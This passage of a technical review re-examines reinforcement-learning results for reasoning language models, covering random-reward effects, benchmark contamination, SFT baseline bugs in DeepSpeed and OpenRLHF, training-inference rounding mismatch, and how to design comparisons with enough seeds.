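Hochlehnert and colleagues next re-tested published models in a single setup, with ten seeds on the small benchmarks and three on MATH-500. One group of RL projects started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its much larger R1. The ± figures are standard deviations.

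| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the re-test found no significant gain. The team also observed that the improvements of all the recent 1.5B models lay within the starting model's own range of scores. This is a good reason to distrust a single run, but it does not show that the averages are equal. DeepScaleR leads the starting model by 8.3 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of about 2.6 points for ten runs each, and Hochlehnert and colleagues accept this improvement as real. Ten runs on 30 questions could not confirm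 or rule out a gain of 1 or 2 points.

### How random rewards can move a model

A random reward has the same expected value under every policy, so the true policy gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which should leave the score flat if the algorithm follows the policy gradient. The score stayed flat with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other answers in the group as the baseline, and with REBEL, which approximates the natural policy gradient. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

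Shao and colleagues trace the movement to clipping. GRPO took eight gradient steps on each batch in their setup. Clipping has no effect at the first step, so the random advantages cancel on average. At later steps some probability ratios have left the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the samples with a positive advantage, while those with a negative advantage still push the token's probability down. Below 0.8 the reverse happens. The expected update is then

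$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla J] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}\left[\begin{cases} +\nabla r_t & \text{if } r_t < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le r_t \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\nabla r_t & \text{if } r_t > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the token's probability ratio and $\mu$ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size.

Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down. A token with probability 0.02 passes the limit at 0.024, so clipping pushes back rare tokens as they become more likely. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, this makes the model concentrate on what it already tended to do.

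Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with random rewards. Before training, 60.9% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Questions on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58% of the gain, averaged over the rewards. Much of this gain did not require training. Forcing the untrained model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

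The direct test supports the clipping account less strongly than the derivation does. Without clipping, the model did not improve on average. But when the team removed clipping from the code, the runs varied wildly and a few reached high scores. When the team instead avoided clipping by taking only one gradient step per batch, the runs were stable but made an eighth as many updates, which could also explain why they did not improve.

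Oertell and colleagues removed language from the problem by using a two-armed bandit, a task with a single choice between two actions, and made both actions equally good on average. REINFORCE developed no preference, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy had favoured, as the clipping account predicts.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can add a bias of its own. Suppose the left turn always gets a reward of 0.1, while the right turn gets 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so both average 0.1. In a group of two answers, one for each turn, the right turn's reward is 0.05 below the group mean when it is 0 and 0.45 above when it is 1. These differences average to zero. After division by the standard deviation, they become −1 nine times in ten and +1 one time in ten, for an average of −0.8, so GRPO trains the model away from a turn that is just as good. This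 bias cannot explain the results with random rewards, where every answer has the same distribution of rewards, but it could matter for tasks with graded rewards. Some recent versions of GRPO leave out the division.

### Memorized questions or familiar tasks

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed that Qwen's training data had included MATH-500 problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and had it generate the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, whose questions were new in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

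They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no one could have published before. Only correct rewards raised the score. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. They concluded that random rewards help the model recall memorized answers. But long arithmetic problems are also a different kind of task from contest problems, so random rewards may have failed because Qwen had no useful habit for them to amplify.

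Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested this alternative. (Its first author is Haoze Wu, and that of *Reasoning or Memorization?* is Mingqi Wu.) They looked for tasks that a model handles well but has not memorized, and measured familiarity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

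$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 16 answers are correct, pass@4 is 45%. The Operation puzzles from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, met both conditions, since neither model could complete any truncated question word for word. SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was unfamiliar to both models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
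|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Random rewards helped Llama on Operation and hurt it on MATH-500, so the effect is not limited to Qwen and does not depend on leaked questions. Other surprising results also varied by benchmark. Training on a single example took Qwen to 65.2% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% it reached with the full data set, but left it at 0.8% on SynLogic.

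Familiarity is an imprecise explanation, because the benchmarks also differed in Qwen's starting score. On one that the team classed as unfamiliar, its single-answer score was 45.2%, and random rewards lowered it by 12.5 points. On one classed as familiar, its score was 17.2%, and random rewards raised it by 13.6 points. *Mirage or Method?* also starts from a low score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, higher than the 57.5% it reached in *Mirage or Method?* after training with random rewards. Part of the gain on Operation may also come from an under-measured starting score, since rewarding only the answer's format added 10 points there.

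*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that random rewards can help where there is no sign of leaked questions, and that clipping makes the model's output more deterministic. Leaked questions and familiar tasks can both contribute to such gains, and Qwen has both on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network, but it counts a question as leaked if the model answers it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. That test would also count questions the model got right only because it had learned to use a better format.

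### Gains that hold up

In every row of the *Mirage or Method?* table, training with correct rewards produced higher scores than training with random or incorrect ones. The difference was largest on the tasks where the model had least to recall. On SynLogic, Qwen's score rose from 1.5% to 42.6%, and no plausible correction to the starting score would remove that gain.

The safest evidence of RL gains in mathematics combines two of the studies' results on Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science problems. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the problems word for word from its first 60%, so there is almost no sign that the questions had leaked. In the other, the standardized tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues, the model scored 17.3% before RL, and three versions trained with RL scored 30.1%, 34.4% and 34.9%. These are gains of 13 to 18 points over a carefully measured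 starting model. The same three versions showed little or no improvement on AIME 2025, scoring between 7.8% and 10.7% against the starting model's 8.7%. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, scored 15.7% on AIME 2025, up from 0.0% before RL.

RL can also fail to add anything when researchers measure the starting model properly. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-weight agent to click and type through simple web pages. Supervised fine-tuning had brought it to a 49.1% success rate (27 of 55 test episodes). They ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate, penalties, seed, starting point and clipping limit. The best runs gained 3.6 points, or two episodes, with a confidence interval that started at zero. Moderate learning rates made the agent worse, and at the highest it failed every episode. One setting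 looked better than the starting model, but it averaged 49.7% when the team repeated it with six training seeds.

A bug in the training code could produce the same null result, so Gan and colleagues ran that code on tasks where the starting agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. On those tasks, GRPO improved performance by up to 22 points. They conclude that GRPO helps when sampling already finds better behaviour than the agent's default, and they suggest measuring that gap before training. The main test used only 55 episodes, so it could have missed a gain of a few points, although an equivalence test placed four of the five best settings within five points of the starting agent.

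These studies cover small open models and short training runs. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, argued in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025) that such runs mostly bring out behaviour the model already has. He expected RL to teach new behaviour at the scale used by leading laboratories, which spend far more computing power on it. The final version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) states that large gains on Qwen can arise without real improvement in capability. A summary published with the paper recommends that researchers include a control run with random or incorrect rewards.

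Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is more dependable than reinforcement learning (RL), but their comparison does not separate the two methods cleanly. The supervised models mostly learned from a stronger model's worked answers, which the RL models did not have. One model in the supervised group, Eurus2 Prime, comes from a paper on RL. The Qwen "instruct" models, which the team used to show that instruction tuning beats RL, had also been trained with RL, according to Shao and colleagues. Other comparisons unfairly favored RL because software bugs had weakened SFT.

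## Two framework bugs that weakened the comparison method in language-model training

Developers usually turn a language model into a reasoning model in two stages, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked answers followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In 2025, several papers reported that merging the stages gave higher scores than this SFT-then-RL pipeline. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, re-tested five of these "mixed-policy" methods and found that a correctly trained pipeline beat all of them on mathematics. They traced much of the reported gain to two software bugs, and in one case poor settings, that had weakened the SFT models.

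### Five ways to blend expert answers into RL

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all of its attempts fail. Mixed-policy methods address this by adding an expert answer as a correct example.

| Method | How it uses expert answers | Source of its SFT comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Adds one expert answer to seven of the model's own | OpenRLHF, with DeepSpeed |
| ReLIFT | Alternates RL with SFT on questions the model fails | Llama-Factory, exact settings unreleased |
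| SRFT | Adds an imitation loss to each RL batch | Its own run, with a low learning rate |
| Prefix-RFT | Starts some answers with the opening of an expert solution | LUFFY's published figures |
| HPT | Imitates the expert if every attempt fails, otherwise uses GRPO | Not described in detail |

OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory are open-source training programs that can both use the DeepSpeed library to spread training over many GPUs. All five methods trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of about 46,000 mathematics questions, with expert answers from DeepSeek-R1.

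### An optimizer that received one micro-batch

A GPU often cannot hold a whole batch of examples, so the program splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. This is called gradient accumulation. To save more GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer in CPU memory, but then it has to copy the gradients there.

From September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the optimizer, although the GPU added up the others correctly. With 64 examples split into four micro-batches, 48 had no effect on the weights. Training still made progress, probably because the size of Adam's updates depends little on the length of the gradient, and a smaller batch still gives a usable direction.

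DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the bug while correcting a step counter that started at the wrong number and changing the condition for copying gradients. Someone pointed out the new fault in a comment on that change, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, Limozin's 2026 correction. To check the correction, he used differential testing, comparing its gradient norms with those from DeepSpeed's ordinary GPU optimizer and from PyTorch's separate distributed-training code. The corrected version matched both.

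A related fault, discovered soon afterwards, made DeepSpeed keep only the last gradient when a program computed several per update through a different setting. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* found that, in a three-layer network, some weights were off by 0.002, twice the learning rate. The correction reduced the error to rounding noise and added automatic tests for both faults.

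### An average of unequal averages

SFT minimizes a loss for each token of the expert answer, and the batch loss should be the average over all tokens. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the correct batch loss is (200 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.1, but OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5. Each token in the small mini-batch counts nine times as much as one in the large mini-batch.

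The same error occurs when several GPUs each average the loss over their own tokens. Limozin and colleagues explain that the code came from pretraining, where programs pack text so that every GPU gets the same number of tokens and the mean of the GPUs' averages equals the average over all tokens. Worked answers vary in length, so in SFT the two almost always differ.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) publicly described this bug on 15 October 2024, and a day later Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledged it in the company's widely used training code. The bug was easy to test for, because switching on gradient accumulation changed the loss when it should not have. The training program verl fixed its version of the bug in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper.

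### Repairing one bug at a time

The five mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug could not affect them. It affected only SFT models trained in other programs and any RL stage that started from them. The averaging bug was less one-sided because early versions of verl also had it. Limozin and colleagues removed it from LUFFY's RL code and from both stages of ReLIFT before re-running both methods.

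To measure the effect of each bug, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with OpenRLHF in four versions and compared the results with SFT in verl. The table gives scores in percent, with standard deviations over three seeds. The average covers five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| SFT version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF as found | 25.8 ± 0.7 | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
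| Averaging repaired | 28.7 ± 2.4 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 35.1 ± 0.9 | 88.6 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 34.9 ± 0.7 | 89.7 ± 1.1 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Independent code (verl) | 33.6 ± 1.4 | 90.0 ± 0.9 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer fix alone added 5.1 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. The averaging fix added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the optimizer fix. With three seeds, the 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the 0.6-point gain is borderline. The agreement between the repaired OpenRLHF and verl is strong evidence that neither has another large bug, unless both share one.

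The two bugs also affected the training curves differently. The optimizer bug shifted the average loss and made the gradient look much smaller, while the averaging bug made the loss fluctuate.

### The pipeline against the five methods

For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues used the verl version of SFT, followed by 500 steps of GRPO. They report two averages, one over six mathematics benchmarks and one over three multiple-choice tests in science and general knowledge, whose questions are unlike those used in training.

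| Method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 RL steps | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, published | – | 59.5 |
| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8 | 56.2 |

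The full pipeline led the best rival, SRFT, by 3.8 points on mathematics. SFT alone beat the published scores of LUFFY and Prefix-RFT.

The paper's claim that the pipeline needs less compute holds only for the 50-step version, which took 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations against LUFFY's 6.65 × 10¹⁹. By the paper's formula, 500 RL steps after SFT take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly twice as many as LUFFY. The 50-step version also has a smaller lead over SRFT, at 2.4 points.

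The gap was much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, which had less mathematics in its pretraining. The pipeline averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks, 22.2 points above the best rival, HPT, which scored 21.5. SFT alone averaged 33.9. After SFT, the model solved about 60% of the training questions when RL began. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%, so most of their attempts earned no reward.

The Llama result does not measure the effect of the bugs, because Limozin and colleagues ran the repair experiment only on Qwen. They also used the full prompt, which Llama followed without trouble after proper SFT. The earlier papers had given Llama a simplified prompt because it could not follow the full one. The published scores of SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT therefore come from a different setup.

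### SRFT and the low learning rate

SRFT's SFT baseline was weak because of its tuning. SRFT trained it with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 128, while LUFFY and ReLIFT used ten times that learning rate and half the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues ran SFT in verl, it averaged 48.3 on the six benchmarks of the repair experiment with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's.

SRFT scored 55.9 on those benchmarks, so its margin over SFT fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. The 7.6 uses the re-run of the weak SFT model. The SRFT paper reported 49.7 for that model, a margin of 6.2. With either margin, a better learning rate for SFT removed about two-thirds or more of the gain. The full SFT-then-RL pipeline averaged 58.9 on the same six benchmarks, three points above SRFT.

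### Weak points of the re-test

Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and took the other scores from the original papers. The LUFFY re-run scored 3.8 points below the published mathematics average, a gap as large as the pipeline's lead over SRFT. If the new test setup gives lower scores in general, the published scores are too high for a fair comparison, and the pipeline's true lead over those methods is larger. If the re-run was faulty, the pipeline should be compared with LUFFY's published score, which it still beats by 6.9 points.

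SRFT remains ahead on the other subjects, 62.5 to 59.9. Most of this lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the pipeline 40.6. With 198 questions, a score can have a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points from random sampling of answers alone, so part of the lead may be luck. SFT alone scored 24.6 on GPQA, no better than guessing among four options, so the pipeline regained most of its ability there during RL.

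A mixed-policy method might also improve a model that had already had proper SFT, but nobody in this dispute tested that combination. Limozin and colleagues note that it would conflict with the original papers' argument for training in a single stage. They also had to assume that ReLIFT and HPT used the faulty software, since neither team had published its full SFT settings. None of the criticized teams appears to have published a reply.

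### Other re-tests of SFT against RL

An earlier comparison, which did not depend on finding the bugs, also favoured the two-stage pipeline. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 expert answers. SFT reached 76.9 on their mathematics tests, and RL afterwards raised the score further. Curves fitted to the other runs levelled off at 72.7 for LUFFY and 74.3 for an improved GRPO.

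SFT had far more data in this comparison, since the RL and mixed-policy runs used a subset of about 37,000 questions. Ding and colleagues report that the RL and mixed-policy methods converged worse on the larger set. With little computing time, LUFFY beat SFT, about 71.5 to 69.8. LUFFY and HPT (which Ding and colleagues call UPT) also learned notably faster on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in the original papers, so the starting model accounts for part of their success.

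A model that looks stronger after SFT can end up weaker after RL, according to *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes SFT models that RL can hardly change. The repairs therefore had to be tested on the whole pipeline. Limozin and colleagues found that RL started with a higher reward and reached a higher final score from the correctly trained model than from the faulty one.

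Weak SFT comparisons have affected other claims too. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that SFT can generalize better than RL when it gets a varied data set and a matching budget of sampled answers. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* reports that SFT on a mixture of reasoning texts was more accurate and used less compute than an RL method that rewards a model for predicting the next piece of a text.

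### Same weights, different probabilities

Two programs can also give different results when neither has a bug. RL systems for language models use one program, the inference engine, to generate answers quickly, and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) reports that the engines differ in numerical precision, low-level routines, and order of addition.

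Even a single inference engine can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

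*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes such differences to parallel threads that add numbers in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical results. It argues that a server processes several users' requests together, and that the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of addition. Routines that keep the order fixed made all 1,000 answers identical, though generation took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test.

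Rounding differences can change benchmark scores. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, even though token choice was not random.

### Training collapse from rounding alone

The policy gradient assumes that the answers come from the policy being trained, so the estimate is biased when the inference engine's probabilities differ from the training engine's. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated this effect with VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities bit for bit. The study compared two REINFORCE training runs of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, one using VeXact and the other using vLLM, a standard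 inference engine.

With vLLM, the reward on the training questions rose to 0.574 by step 280 and then fell to 0.255, while with VeXact it reached 0.753. On AIME 2024, the vLLM run ended at 0.067 and the VeXact run at 0.534. The engines differed little on average, but in a smaller model the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

The team also tested GRPO on a model with 1.7 billion weights. GRPO needs each token's probability under the old policy, which can be taken from the inference engine or recomputed in the training engine. With vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 using the inference engine's probabilities and eventually to almost zero using recomputed ones, while it stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. Runs with more seeds led to the same conclusion.

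Recomputing also defeats Huang and colleagues' check that every probability ratio equals 1 before the first update. If the training engine computes both probabilities, the ratio is 1 even though a different distribution produced the answers.

### Algorithmic gains that vanish with three more bits

Researchers have proposed several algorithms to correct the mismatch, and how much they seem to help depends on the number format. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values with low precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format uses three more bits for precision, so its next number after 1 is about 1.0010.

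*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithms on 1,460 questions that the starting model already answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should approach 100% on these questions. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one training program and 84% in another, then collapsed. The most stable correction, which discards answers on which the engines disagree too much, reached 95%. A paper comparing the two would have reported a gain of more than ten points for the correction.

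In FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically. There, a basic policy gradient with an importance weight (the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's) beat every correction method run in BF16. It reached 99% accuracy and scored 39% on AIME 2024, against 34% for the best BF16 method. Switching a finished model between formats barely changed its scores, so the benefit came from training. Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models and other model families, and FP16 was again more stable.

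According to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), FP16 does not completely remove the mismatch, and two separate codebases can also contain different bugs. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts, are especially vulnerable because a rounding error can change which parts the model uses.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, developed a correction for such models. The importance weight can be very large for a few tokens, which makes the gradient noisy, so most corrections cap it at a fixed value. They showed that the weight is

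$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ measures the disagreement between the engines. If $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, a token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 2.8, and one with probability 0.99 gets 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 would cut only the unlikely token's weight, although the engines disagree equally about both. Their cap, $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, tightens as the token becomes more likely. With $\lambda = 1$ it limits the weights to 1.9 and 1.01.

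The method had the highest average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models that Yu and colleagues tested, but the result depends on a small detail of the code. For very likely tokens, the cap would otherwise come so close to 1 that it would act on rounding errors in the stored probabilities instead of real disagreement. Yu and colleagues prevent this by keeping $1-p$ at 0.005 or above in the cap. Without that floor, average accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%.

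## Designing a comparison that shows where a gain comes from

The re-examinations in the earlier sections traced published gains back to their causes. Researchers can do much of that work in advance by designing a comparison in which only one thing differs. Each of the seven steps below guards against a failure seen in the earlier cases. Much of the procedure follows the guide to experimental design by Patterson and colleagues.

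### Step 1: State the claim as a difference between two programs

The claim "Our method beats PPO" compares two sets of decisions. A testable version names one change and keeps the rest the same, such as "In this PPO program, with equal tuning, replacing the clip with a KL penalty raises the mean return over the last 100,000 of one million steps on these ten tasks." Researchers who write this down before the first run cannot later choose the task, training length or score that makes their method look best.

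The claim also has to specify the task. Castro trained deep Q-learning on Atari games and found large effects on the score from changing how many frames each action lasts, how many recent screens the network receives, and whether joystick moves that do nothing in a particular game are hidden. Two teams can therefore both report results "on Atari" after training on different problems. Castro also asks researchers to state the discount factors used for training and for scoring, because agents usually learn from discounted rewards while papers report undiscounted totals.

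Some ideas fit into several algorithms. To test a new way of sampling stored experience, Patterson and colleagues would add it to two existing algorithms and compare each modified version with its original. Comparing the modified version of one algorithm with the original of the other would not show whether the new sampling method helped, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

### Step 2: Put both methods in one program and check it against another

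A shared codebase removes differences such as the change in episode limit that more than doubled PPO's score on Atlantis. It can still contain a bug that affects only one method, so researchers should check that an independent implementation of the comparison method reaches the same score (differential testing).

Patterson and colleagues re-ran the comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah from the paper that introduced SAC, using 30 runs instead of the original five. The DDPG code came from the rllab library, where they found a probable bug that treated the time limit as a real end of the episode. They could not establish whether the bug had affected the original DDPG scores. They also could not match the published SAC score from the paper's description alone. The SAC code had the agent act at random for its first 10,000 steps, which the paper did not report, and adding this phase closed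 the gap.

The program that measures the score needs the same care. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports a trained language model with 14 billion weights that won by 16.7 points when it always chose the most likely token. With its "thinking" mode on, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, it lost by 23.6 points. Verma's rule is to run the starting model and the trained model through the same script, with the same prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction, and to report those settings with the score.

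### Step 3: Give both methods the same tuning

Equal tuning means the same number of trials and the same search tool for both methods. Ablated versions need retuning too. If the best value lies at the edge of the tested range, the search should continue beyond it.

Tuning can take more compute than the final comparison. A modest search of 20 settings, with three runs per setting for each of four versions of the program on each of ten tasks, takes 2,400 runs.

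### Step 4: Test the idea and the code changes in every combination

A new method usually includes code changes that are not part of its main idea. Testing both the old and new methods with and without those changes gives four versions, as in the two-by-two comparison of PPO and TRPO. Comparing only the old program with the complete new one would attribute the whole gain to the main idea, including any part that came from the code changes.

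The SAC experiment has the same structure, with the random phase as the code change. Patterson and colleagues tuned DDPG better and ran both algorithms with and without the phase. The phase improved both algorithms significantly, and without it DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Comparing SAC with the phase to DDPG without it would have attributed the benefit of 10,000 random actions to SAC. The result covers one task, and the team also changed DDPG's exploration noise.

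Testing every combination of many code changes soon takes too many runs. Turning all the code changes on or off together takes fewer runs and separates the effect of the idea from the effect of the code, but it does not identify which code change matters.

### Step 5: Report fresh seeds, with intervals and enough runs

After tuning, the researchers retrain every version with new seeds and report an interval for the difference in performance between versions, so that they don't mistake lucky seeds for a gain. A short calculation gives the number of runs needed.

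Suppose the runs of each method scatter with a standard deviation σ, and one method is truly better by Δ. With n runs per method, the observed gap has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The usual test, at 5% significance, declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap lay exactly at that threshold, the test would detect it only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting Δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

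$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Verma measured a spread of about 5 percentage points between training runs. The numbers in the table are calculated from that spread, then multiplied by four versions and ten tasks.

| True gain | Runs per method | Four versions, one task | Four versions, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 64 | 640 |
| 3 points | 44 | 176 | 1,760 |
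| 2 points | 99 | 396 | 3,960 |

At one hour per run, the last entry would take 165 days on one machine. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

The formula uses the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, which means the test produces a false alarm in one of 20 comparisons between equally good methods and misses one true gain in five. Ten separate tests at the 5% level, one per task, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the required number of runs from 16 to 27.

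*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gave an early version of this calculation for deep RL. It also reports a false positive, in which two algorithms that performed equally well on HalfCheetah gave a p-value of 0.031 with five seeds each. The paper recommends Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances.

The formula also assumes that the researchers know σ and that scores follow a bell curve. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14, so confirming a 5-point gain could take from 6 to 130 runs. Rare failures break the bell-curve assumption. In Patterson and colleagues' tests, deep Q-learning failed on about 5% of runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the interval is too narrow and too optimistic.

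Small studies also exaggerate the gains they detect. With five runs per method and a spread of 5 points, an observed gap must exceed about 7 points to be significant. A true 5-point gain reaches that threshold less than a third of the time, and only when chance has inflated the observed gap.

### What pairing and more tasks save

Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference in scores within each pair. If a seed gives both methods a hard start, the subtraction removes its effect. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

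Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared a learned tax policy with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy, and measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. With 22 shared seeds, the paired interval for the change in wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

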